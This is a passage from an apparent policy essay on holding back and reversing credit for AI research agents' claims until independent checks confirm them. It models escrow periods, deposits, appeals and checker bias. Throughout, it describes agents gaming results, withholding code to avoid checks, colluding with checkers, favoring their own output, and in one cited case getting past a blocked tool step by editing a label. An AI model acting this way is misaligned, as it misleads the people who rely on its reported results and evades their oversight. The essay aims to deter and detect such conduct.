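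This lag varies widely between publishers. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, compared 46,087 retractions and found a median lag of 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society, 480 days at Hindawi and 1,568 days at PLoS. The differences partly reflect how publishers look for problems. IEEE announced a proactive approach in 2019. Hindawi's retractions surged in 2022 and 2023, when its new owner, Wiley, investigated paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers. AI research had a similar surge in retractions. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* covers 335 retracted AI-related articles. Journals retracted nearly half of them in 2023, and the most common year of publication was 2022.

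The lag also varies with the type of flaw, but not consistently. In *Retractions in Rheumatology*, the median lag was 18 months for misconduct and 13 months for data errors. In *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*, the order was reversed, with averages of 1.4 years for misconduct and 2.3 years for honest errors. Investigators find a kind of fraud sooner when they target it, and the mass retractions of 2023 explain much of the reversal because most of the nursing papers they removed were only a year old.

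Retraction data, like the PRA's figures, miss problems that take a long time to discover. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* found that newer papers were retracted much sooner after publication, with a correlation of −0.56 between publication year and time to retraction. Part of this pattern arises because a paper published in 2023 can't yet have taken five years to retract. In rheumatology, 18 percent of retractions took more than five years.

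### How long a check takes

Many flawed papers probably never appear in these figures. Oppenlaender's ten publishers retracted about 11 of every 10,000 papers, but people who look for problems have found far more. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran a 19-day challenge to reproduce papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. In 23 percent of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

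The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a paper with one contested claim may be mostly right and would rarely deserve retraction. Independent teams also reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so some of the failures were probably the checkers' own mistakes. Still, the challenge produced this evidence in less than three weeks. Joining also took little computing power, and Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of GPU credit to each of the first 750 participants.

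Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of a check more precisely in *RECLAIM*. They asked four AI models to reproduce one result, chosen in advance, from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another machine learning conference. In one case, a method for adapting an image model had to reach 79.42 percent accuracy, within a set tolerance, on a standard collection of satellite photographs. The average attempt cost $12.21 in model use and computing time, or $66 per confirmed reproduction when failed attempts are included.

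Success depended heavily on what the original researchers had released. The best model reproduced 41 percent of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights. The best rate fell to 27 percent when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15 percent when it also had no code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that replicated 162 of 255 papers without the original code. Salunkhe's team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so their rates probably understate what the strongest agents can do.

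Agents can rebuild some papers from the text alone when given more structure. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, had an agent rebuild four papers three times each. The agent had to log every run and pass automatic checks before it could finish. Typical times ranged from 1.9 to 6.9 hours, depending on the paper. Other checks test whether a conclusion holds under different but reasonable analysis choices. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had agents run such checks on ten published papers, at a median cost of $56 and 3.2 hours of agent time per paper.

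All of these checks ran on computers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, points out that a new drug molecule can face a decade of clinical testing and that some theoretical ideas wait even longer for confirmation.

### A formula for the waiting period

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how a developer might choose a fixed release date. Suppose flaws surface at a constant rate of μ per day, so that the average discovery lag is 1/μ days. By day T, a share 1 − exp(−μT) of the flaws has surfaced. Meanwhile the held credit loses value at a rate of δ per day, which leaves exp(−δT) of it. The developer picks T to maximize

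(1 − exp(−μT)) · exp(−δT).

The best date comes when the gain from one more day of discoveries equals the loss from one more day of waiting:

μ·exp(−μT) = δ·(1 − exp(−μT)).

Solving for T gives

T = (1/μ) · ln(1 + μ/δ),

and the share of flaws caught by then is μ/(μ + δ).

| Average discovery lag | Value lost per day | Best wait | Flaws caught | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1% | 11 days | 97% | 90% |
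| 30 days | 1% | 44 days | 77% | 64% |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 106 days | 97% | 90% |
| 918 days | 1% | 95 days | 10% | 39% |
| 918 days | 0.1% | 676 days | 52% | 51% |

The last two rows use the average retraction lag. At a loss of 1 percent a day, the developer should wait about three months and will catch only a tenth of the flaws. Waiting longer would lose more than the extra discoveries are worth. However slowly flaws surface, the best wait never exceeds 1/δ, which is 100 days at this rate. Hoffmann and colleagues' payout date for a bank with a constant failure rate, 1/Δr, has the same form. Faster discovery helps much more than a longer wait. Cutting the average lag from 30 days to three raises the share caught from 77 to 97 percent and shortens the wait by a month.

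The right value of δ depends on what the developer is holding back. For a training signal, δ is high because the model keeps changing. For computing time, δ reflects the value lost by delaying follow-up work, since a good method sits unused while the developer waits and a newer one may overtake it. If findings about language models typically lose half their value in 15 months, as Queen and Zou's retests loosely suggest, δ is about 0.15 percent a day, and with a 30-day lag the best wait is 94 days. For a fee owed to an operator, δ is mostly the cost of borrowing. At 10 percent a year, δ is about 0.027 percent a day, and the best wait is 144 days.

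The weakest part of the model is its assumption that false claims are discovered at a constant rate. Hindawi's retractions came in a burst, and a developer's own audits might too. If no one examines a batch of claims until day 60, an escrow that ends on day 44 will catch none of the false ones. The model also leaves out the harm a false claim does while the credit is in escrow. Other teams can build on the claim as soon as it appears.

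### Claims that nobody checks

A bank learns that a loan is bad when the borrower stops paying, even if no one investigates. But a false research claim may go unnoticed until someone tries to replicate it or build on it, and for many claims no one ever does.

The formula doesn't account for how many claims people check. If they check only one in ten, then with a 30-day lag and a loss of 1 percent a day, the share of flaws caught drops from 77 percent to under 8 percent. But the formula still gives 44 days as the best wait, because dividing the whole expression by ten does not move its peak. A developer that followed it would release nearly all the credit for flawed claims, with no warning that anything was wrong.

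A fixed date also rewards claims that are hard to check. For example, a gamed claim might earn 1,000 GPU-hours of follow-up work, all held for 44 days. If the agent publishes its code and the claim has an 80 percent chance of being checked, the agent keeps 385 hours on average. If it withholds the code and the chance falls to 10 percent, it keeps 923 hours. Sound claims keep their credit either way, so selecting agents by credit earned would favor those that game results and withhold code. The RECLAIM results suggest that withholding code would work, since every model did worst on papers without it.

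### Releasing credit after a completed check

Tomašev and colleagues propose releasing escrowed income when a discovery is replicated instead of on a set date, though they have not tested the scheme. When an AI system announced a discovery and began to earn licensing income from it, a market would lock some of the income in escrow and offer an independent laboratory a bounty to repeat the experiment. The system would receive the escrowed money only after the laboratory succeeded. If the replication failed, everyone doing follow-up work would get an automatic notice.

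For claims that agents can check quickly, this approach is better than the 44-day wait. Suppose a check takes three days and catches 80 percent of gamed claims. If credit loses 1 percent of its value a day, it loses only 3 percent during the check. Over the 44-day wait it loses 36 percent, and the wait catches 77 percent of flaws even if every flaw eventually surfaces.

The developer has to pay for the check. If two in five claims are gamed and a check costs $66, checking saves money whenever acting on a gamed claim would waste more than about $206, ignoring the cost of wrongly rejecting sound claims. Salunkhe and colleagues priced GPU time at $2 an hour, so $206 buys about 100 hours, a tenth of the follow-up work in the example.

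Much depends on what counts as a completed check. In Hans and Bilionis's test, the agent chose its own standard for whether each result matched the paper, and all 158 results passed. When Hans and Bilionis applied fixed thresholds to 39 numerical results, two failed, including a coefficient with an error of 16.4 percent against a limit of 10 percent. In the RECLAIM test, the agents counted 128 results as reproduced, but a separate AI auditor that examined their logs confirmed only 73. Someone other than the checker should therefore set the target and the pass mark before the check begins, and someone else should judge the evidence.

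It also helps to hide the original result from the checker. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) used 310 tasks in which an agent had to recreate a figure from a paper without seeing the original plot. This prevents simple copying, but a matching figure confirms one result, not necessarily the paper's conclusion. A reproducible claim can also depend on one favorable choice. All ten papers in *When AI Analysts Disagree* passed a basic reproduction check before the agents tested how sensitive the results were to other choices.

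Failed checks are harder to interpret. In 76 of the 400 RECLAIM attempts, the agent followed the paper's method faithfully but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell the agents' errors from random variation or differences in hardware, and they had no human reproductions for comparison. If a developer had used the best model as the checker and canceled credit after every failed attempt, 59 percent of the papers with full code and data would have lost their credit, even if all of them were correct. A developer needs a third outcome, "inconclusive," which keeps the credit in escrow while a different checker tries to reproduce the paper.

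Tomašev and colleagues also worry that the original system and the checker might agree to approve a false result and split the escrow. They recommend choosing checkers at random and hiding from them whose work they are examining and what other checkers have found. A checker caught colluding would lose its permissions and a deposit. These precautions may not be enough if the original system and the checker run on the same model, because both systems could make the same mistake without colluding.

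An escrow that depends on an event still needs a deadline, or credit for an unpopular claim could stay locked forever. But if the developer automatically releases the credit at the deadline, it is back to rewarding claims that nobody checked. At the deadline, the developer should instead either commission a check or cancel the credit because the claim isn't worth checking. British banks freeze vesting while they investigate an employee, and a developer could likewise hold the credit past the deadline if a check is already under way.

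The strongest objection to holding credit until a result is checked is that agents might abandon research that takes years to confirm. Tomašev and colleagues note that ordinary markets already favor short-term work that is easy to verify. For slower work, they suggest certificates that entitle the holder to a share of any later reward. Investors could buy part of a certificate at the start, funding the research and taking on the risk. However, there is no agreed way to measure an idea's eventual value, and agents might flood the market with speculative ideas, hoping for a payout. A simpler option is for the developer to fund long-term projects from a budget that doesn't depend on escrowed credit.

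### Single or gradual release

British bonuses vest in yearly installments, and a developer could release research credit gradually too, but doing so on a fixed schedule weakens the escrow. With the same 30-day lag and loss of 1 percent a day, a developer that releases a quarter of the credit every 11 days can cancel an average of 57 percent of the credit for flawed claims, compared with 77 percent if it releases everything on day 44. The credit loses less value before release, but the quantity that the formula maximizes still falls by 16 percent.

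Installments make more sense when each one follows new evidence. A developer might release some credit when a checker reruns the code successfully, more when another team rebuilds the method from the description, and the rest when the result holds on fresh data. Bank installments can vest on schedule even when the bank has learned nothing new. Staged release would also suit an operator with wages to pay, since the first check might take only a day.

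### Should every claim wait as long?

Until 2025, Britain set longer deferral periods for people with more responsibility, and Hoffmann and colleagues' model also gives a reason not to set one minimum for everyone. The case for varying the period is stronger in research, where a check can take anywhere from a few hours to a decade. The table shows one proposal for doing this, with deadlines that are rough, untested guesses.

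| Claim | Check that releases the credit | Deadline for the check |
|---|---|---|
| A score produced with published code and data | Independent rerun | Days |
| A new training method | Rebuild and test on fresh data | Weeks |
| A result the developer will use to train its next major model | Two independent rebuilds and a test of other analysis choices | Weeks to months |
| A drug candidate | Laboratory work, then clinical trials | Years |

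Claims with higher stakes get more checking here, which makes the wait for credit longer. A longer wait would do little good if no one used the time to test the claim. But some flaws appear only in use, so for the third kind of claim a developer might hold part of the credit for some time after the checks.

The best argument for a single escrow period comes from the PRA's reasons for moving to a single four-year deferral period. It expected one period to make the rules simpler, easier to understand and therefore more effective. It also pointed out that four years is a minimum, so banks can choose longer periods to suit their own risks. Senior managers would still face longer clawback periods and personal accountability rules, which reduced the need for a separate deferral period for them. In a research escrow, if the period varied by type of claim, operators would also try to describe each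 claim as the type with the shortest wait.

But Britain was choosing between four and seven years, while a single period for research would be far too long for a benchmark score or far too short for a drug. The developer can keep most of the simplicity by requiring a completed check for every claim before its credit leaves escrow. To stop operators from choosing the easiest category, it could assign the check when it approves the experiment, before anyone knows the result.

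## Terms for reversing research credit

A developer has to hold back enough credit and check enough claims to make gaming less rewarding than honest work. Banking experience suggests that a failed check should be enough to cancel credit the developer hasn't released, but that the developer should need proof of deceit to take anything more. Nobody has tried these terms together on AI research agents. The nearest precedents are a 2016 proposal for refunding research money and several 2026 schemes that would make AI agents post deposits or wait for their fees.

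### Money back for research that fails to replicate

In April 2016 Michael Rosenblatt, chief medical officer of the drug company Merck, suggested that universities offer companies a full or partial refund for findings that others can't reproduce. Drug companies often repeat academic experiments before building projects on them. Reichman (2016), in *Big Pharma, "Money-Back Guarantees," and Academic Freedom*, quotes Rosenblatt's estimate that repeating the experiments took two to six people one to two years, at an average cost of $500,000 to $2 million. The biotechnology company Amgen had reported in 2012 that it could confirm the findings of only six of 53 landmark cancer papers. Rosenblatt thought refunds would make academics more careful about which data they brought forward.

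The proposal also included a reward. According to *Would paying by results improve reproducibility?* (2016), a sympathetic blog post, companies would give universities extra money to adopt more reliable methods and, where necessary, repeat their own experiments before offering a finding. Rosenblatt, who wasn't speaking for Merck, suggested piloting the idea.

Reichman objected that the company asking for a refund would also report whether the replication had failed. Reichman blamed flawed studies mainly on pressure to publish, poor training and weak peer review, and thought refunds would discourage promising but uncertain research. David Winwood, a business development executive at a research center in Louisiana, doubted that many public universities had the money or the legal authority to sign such a deal.

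Eric Topol, director of the Scripps Translational Science Institute, wanted openness instead of refunds. His editorial in The BMJ, summarized in Medical Xpress' *Money back guarantees for non-reproducible results?* (2016), called for researchers to make their protocols, planned hypotheses and raw data available for review. A longer extract in the blog post *thatll preach* (2016) includes his point that clinical trials had similar faults, and that trials funded by drug companies often switched their planned outcomes.

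Escrow resolves Winwood's objection, because nobody has to return money they haven't received, but it doesn't resolve Reichman's. A developer that checks claims itself saves computing time or fees whenever a claim fails, so someone else should decide disputed cases. The openness Topol describes would make checks cheaper, but it doesn't ensure that anyone does them. Checks on computer experiments already cost far less than Rosenblatt's estimate, as Salunkhe and colleagues' agents showed.

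### Escrow and deposits for AI agents

Some of the 2026 schemes, including the replication escrow that Tomašev and colleagues proposed, deal directly with research credit. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) proposes that authors declare their main claims and feasible tests for them, and that later recognition depend on the evidence for each claim. A forecasting system would estimate which claims most needed checking, and the journal or conference would spend a replication budget on those.

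*Traxia* (2026), a framework for publishing by AI agents, lets an agent or institution stake some of its reputation score as a bounty on an open question. The bounty goes to an agent whose answer passes review, and the poster has 14 days to appeal the award to a human panel. This is a much weaker check than waiting for a replication, because reviewers may accept a gamed claim and the 14 days may pass before anyone tests it.

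At least one system that puts stakes on claims is already running. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) describes AITRAP, a society of AI agents that explore problems by extending one another's work. An agent can register a pattern it has found as a claim, and others can challenge that claim under fixed rules, with value at stake.

Other schemes cover agents' work in general. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes holding an agent's fee in escrow until its work passes an evaluation. If the agent also handled the customer's money, its provider would post collateral, and the customer could buy insurance. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents deposit GPU-hours and lose them if they break a contract, but it leaves the details to future work. *AgentCity* (2026) also penalizes delay. An agent that misses a deadline for proving its work loses part of its stake, set at 50 units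 by default.

A deposit can be larger than the reward, so it can deter gaming even when the threat of losing the reward would not. But it favors operators with money to lock up, and operators also lose the deposit when an honest claim fails.

### How much to hold and how often to check

Suppose a sound claim earns 1.0 unit of credit and passes a check 90 percent of the time. A gamed claim looks more impressive, so it earns 1.5, but it passes only 20 percent of the time. The developer cancels the held part after a failed check and releases it if the claim passes or nobody checks it. If h is the share held, q the share of claims checked and p the chance of passing, a claim keeps on average

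credit × (1 − h × q × (1 − p)).

| Share held | Claims checked | Upfront share recovered after a failure | Sound claim keeps | Gamed claim keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | All | Never | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| 60% | All | Never | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 60% | Half | Never | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| 60% | Half | Half the time | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| 60% | Half | Always | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Without recovery, sound claims earn more only if the share of credit held (h) times the share of claims checked (q) is above about 0.45. A developer that checks every claim needs to hold slightly less than half the credit, while one that checks half of them needs to hold 91 percent. If it checks fewer than 45 percent, holding all the credit isn't enough.

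Recovering the upfront share has the same effect as holding back more credit. With 60 percent held and half the claims checked, the developer would have to recover the upfront share after at least 77 percent of failures for gaming to earn less credit than honest work. That rate is optimistic, given how hard banks find it to get money back from former employees.

Refusing to release credit for unchecked claims is also of limited help. If 60 percent of credit is held and half the claims are checked, sound claims would end up with 0.67 and gamed ones with 0.69, because gamed claims receive more credit upfront.

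Better targeting works without more checks. If two in five claims are gamed, a developer could check 80 percent of those and 30 percent of the sound ones, which is still half of all claims. Under the original rule with 60 percent held, gamed claims would then keep 0.92 and sound ones 0.98. The developer would need a fairly good guess about which claims are suspect. A cheap audit of whether anyone could rerun the work at all would provide some clues. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, recommends this audit when reruns are too expensive to be routine. Missing run records or random seeds (the numbers needed to repeat a program's random choices) would make a claim more likely to be checked.

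If the developer can check only a random quarter of claims, it would have to hold a deposit of 1.3 units as well as all the credit to make gaming unprofitable. The operator would lose both each time a claim failed a check. Because some checks are mistaken, this would happen to one sound claim in 40.

These figures assume that operators respond to average credit, or that the developer selects agents by it.

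### A failed check or proven deceit

Held research credit should follow the British rule that lets a bank cancel a deferred bonus without proving fault. An agent whose claim fails a fair check hasn't earned the rest of its reward, whatever it intended, just as an executive hasn't earned a bonus based on wrong figures.

Requiring proof of deceit would also undo the deterrent. If the developer could prove deceit in only one in four gamed claims that failed, the gamed claim in the example would keep 1.32 units on average with 60 percent of the credit held in escrow, while a sound claim would keep 1.0.

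Many unsound claims involve no obvious deceit. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Under a rule that required proof of deceit, it would probably have kept the credit for that finding.

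Published counts also mix the two kinds of failure. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 80 percent of agent runs produced "fabricated or invalid" results, a category that could include both invented data and broken experiments.

The penalty for proven deceit should go beyond losing the held credit. *Research-Native by Construction* also describes runs in which an agent marked a manuscript as final by changing a label after the proper tool had blocked that step. Logs can prove this kind of conduct, and the developer could then recover the upfront share, take a deposit and stop using that version of the agent. It should do so even if the claim is true, just as British regulators want banks to consider cutting pay when a forbidden risk does no damage.

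The check should test the claim under the conditions the agent stated, including which models it covers.

### Why a weight update is hard to undo

Most of the pay that the two Wells Fargo executives lost was money the bank had not yet given them. Cancelling a reward before its release matters even more when the reward is a training signal, because afterward there is no separate sum to take back.

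Suppose the developer trains the agent on a claim as soon as it arrives. The training step changes the weights from w₀ to

w₁ = w₀ + d₀,

where d₀ is the adjustment that rewards the claim. The next step adds an adjustment calculated from the new weights:

w₂ = w₁ + d(w₁).

If the developer later subtracts d₀, it is left with w₀ + d(w₁), whereas without the claim it would have had w₀ + d(w₀). These differ because the second adjustment depended on the first, and the difference can grow over thousands of steps. Each adjustment also usually combines many attempts, so the developer would first have to isolate the claim's contribution.

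Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the model's own attempts become material for later training. Suppose an agent reports only its best run in 10 percent of its papers, and rewarding one such paper raises this to 11 percent. The agent then gets rewarded for this more often, which raises the rate further, and after four months it is 30 percent. Removing the original adjustment might lower it by only one percentage point.

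Restoring a copy of the model saved before the reward removes the harmful adjustment, along with all later training. The developer can repeat that training without the claim at roughly the original cost, but the model will make different attempts and turn out somewhat differently.

Rolling back the model doesn't recover the computing time it has used, withdraw the papers it has published, or change other models trained on its output. The restored model also has no trace of the failed check, so it is as likely as before to make the same kind of claim. Rollback makes sense when a faulty grader has rewarded thousands of gamed claims, but rarely for a single claim.

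This is another reason for the developer to train on an immediate judgment of the agent's method and hold back only follow-up computing time and fees.

### Freezing credit during a dispute

When someone challenges a claim, the developer should freeze any unreleased credit for that claim until a checker has decided, as British banks do with deferred bonuses during investigations. Without a freeze, an operator could gain by prolonging the dispute until the release date.

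*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a similar procedure for customers' complaints about AI agents. The provider registers a promise and deposits money before anyone uses the agent, and can't change the terms afterward. When a customer files a complaint, the system sets aside a fixed payout, which goes to the customer if they prove the violation and otherwise returns to the provider's reserve.

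A reserve can run short when many claims fail together. If the reserve holds £100,000 and a payout is £60,000, a second complaint has to wait until the provider adds money or wins the first case. Research claims that share a faulty dataset could all fail in the same week, so a developer should group claims that share code or data when it sets the deposit.

British banks freeze all of an employee's unvested awards. In research, freezing everything an operator is owed would let a rival do a lot of damage with one baseless challenge. Freezing only the claims that share the suspect method, code or data would be fairer. The challenger could also post a small deposit and lose it if the challenge had no reasonable basis.

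Agents may act on a disputed claim before anyone can resolve the dispute. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance for high-value agreements, but notes that these measures work only at human speed. The developer should therefore mark the claim as disputed immediately, so that other agents stop relying on it.

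### Claims built on a failed claim

Later claims should not automatically lose credit when an earlier one fails. Suppose one agent reports a new training method, and a second agent uses it to show that cleaner data reduces errors. If the second agent compared clean and ordinary data under the same conditions, its result may hold even if the method is useless. But if it reported that the method also works on larger models, that claim is probably wrong too.

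The American rule on restatements, which recalculates each executive's bonus, is a better guide here than the Swiss cuts, which were based on rank. A developer could freeze credit for claims that depend on a failed result, recheck them without it, and cancel credit only for what no longer holds. The agent that made the failed claim should lose any credit it earned because others built on that claim. This follow-on credit could be a large part of the reward in AITRAP, where taxes and fees make the value of an agent's contribution depend on what others do with it.

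The developer can reverse research credit only if agents record which earlier claims they used. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns of "replication laundering", in which one AI system cites another's claim as evidence and the claim later reappears as a confirmation. A citation count would show growing support even though nobody had repeated the experiment. Even an honest system can revive a failed idea if it searches only older papers. The paper's example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. A large multi-laboratory test in 2016 found little support for it.

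If dependent claims can lose credit, agents have a reason to check a result before building on it. They also have a reason to hide where an idea came from, so leaving out a known dependency should count as misconduct.

### Who shares the loss

Operators should lose money when their agents' claims fail, and supervising agents should lose computing time if they approved the work. When British banks cut junior employees' deferred pay, senior managers usually lost nothing, so a developer should decide in advance who else is responsible.

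The operator can influence quality because it usually chooses the underlying model. *Research-Native by Construction* cites a study of more than 25,000 scientific-agent runs in which the model accounted for 41.4 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 1.5 percent for the software around it. The risk of losing its fee therefore gives the operator a reason to choose a more reliable model. The same study found that agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the runs' records, which suggests that an operator shouldn't assume an agent will use the evidence it has.

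Penalizing a supervising agent is more complicated. If it is a copy of the model that made the error, taking computing time from both copies may achieve no more than taking it from one. The penalty is useful only if the developer chooses supervisors separately and can see whether each one examined the evidence. A supervisor that loses credit whenever a problem is found may also learn to overlook problems, as a bank manager might. The developer could reduce this risk by returning the supervisor's lost time if it reports an error before an outside check finds it.

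The operator is harder to replace than an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that reputation penalties fail if an agent can return under a new identity. British buy-out rules deal with a similar problem when bankers change jobs. In research, the developer should attach the record to the legal owner as well as the agent. The developer would still need a deposit, because the owner can close one firm and open another.

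### Appeals and second checks

A developer should allow a second check before permanently cancelling credit, since independent teams in Hugging Face's challenge sometimes disagreed about the same paper. British banks likewise hear from the employee before deciding whether to cut a bonus.

Suppose the developer checks every claim and holds back 60 percent of the credit, but cancels the held credit only if two checks fail. If the checkers' errors are independent, a sound claim keeps 0.99 units, up from 0.94 when one failed check is enough, and a gamed claim keeps 0.92, up from 0.78. Sound claims still earn more, but the difference is smaller.

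An appeal fee could reduce the number of second checks on gamed claims. If the operator paid 0.25 units to appeal and got them back when the claim passed, it would lose 0.02 units on average by appealing a gamed claim and gain 0.52 by appealing a sound one. However, an operator may believe a claim that its agent gamed, so the fee won't stop every appeal of a gamed claim.

The second checker should not know the first result and should use a different model. If the two checkers disagree, a person with no stake in the outcome should examine the evidence. Human review of thousands of small claims would be slow and expensive, so the developer might limit it to claims above a certain value.

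### Checkers that favor their own work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that models preferred their own output to better human work. A checker with this bias might pass claims that resemble its own output. If the pass rate for gamed claims in the example rose from 20 to 50 percent, with 60 percent of credit held and every claim checked, gamed claims would keep 1.05 units of credit, more than the 0.94 that sound claims keep.

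*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured models' preference for their own work while controlling for its quality. Eight models answered 620 questions from US physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favored themselves, placing their own answers 1.22 positions higher on average, so hiding an author's name from a checker isn't enough to prevent the bias. Naming the models reduced it by 0.09 positions.

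The preference was about half as large when the models judged simulated conversations with patients, and it persisted when Ansari and colleagues removed the grading criteria. A stronger checker may not be fairer. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater ability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

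These studies were about judging answers, and a checker that reruns code and compares a number with a fixed pass mark has less room for favoritism. The bias matters more when the checker decides whether a result supports a broader conclusion or whether a failed attempt counts. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. Different models may still miss some of the same errors. A developer could also insert claims it knows to be false and measure how often each checker passes them.

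### Honest failures and gaming elsewhere

Holding credit back can make an honest agent too cautious, which is Reichman's objection to refunds. Suppose a safe claim earns 1.0 and passes 90 percent of the time, while an ambitious one earns 1.2 and passes 60 percent of the time. Without escrow, the ambitious claim earns more. If 60 percent of the credit is held and every claim is checked, the ambitious claim earns 0.91 on average and the safe one 0.94.

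A small extra reward for ambitious claims that pass would correct this. In the example, 0.05 units would be enough. A gamed claim presented as ambitious would gain only 0.01 units on average because it rarely passes. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also proposes extra reward for exploratory work that others have validated, and warns that easily tested, incremental claims may crowd out harder questions. It proposes using expert judgment for claims that can't be meaningfully tested in the near term.

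The developer should also give credit for well-run experiments that find nothing. Otherwise, an agent that has used up its budget on an idea that didn't work has to choose between earning no credit and making a doubtful claim.

Agents can also shift their gaming to whatever the developer leaves out of escrow, just as companies with new clawbacks manipulated their accounts less but cut spending more. If a developer holds back credit for accuracy but chooses which agents to run by counting their papers or citations, agents that produce many weak papers or cite one another will still get more computing time. The developer would have to apply the same checks to those counts or stop using them to choose agents.
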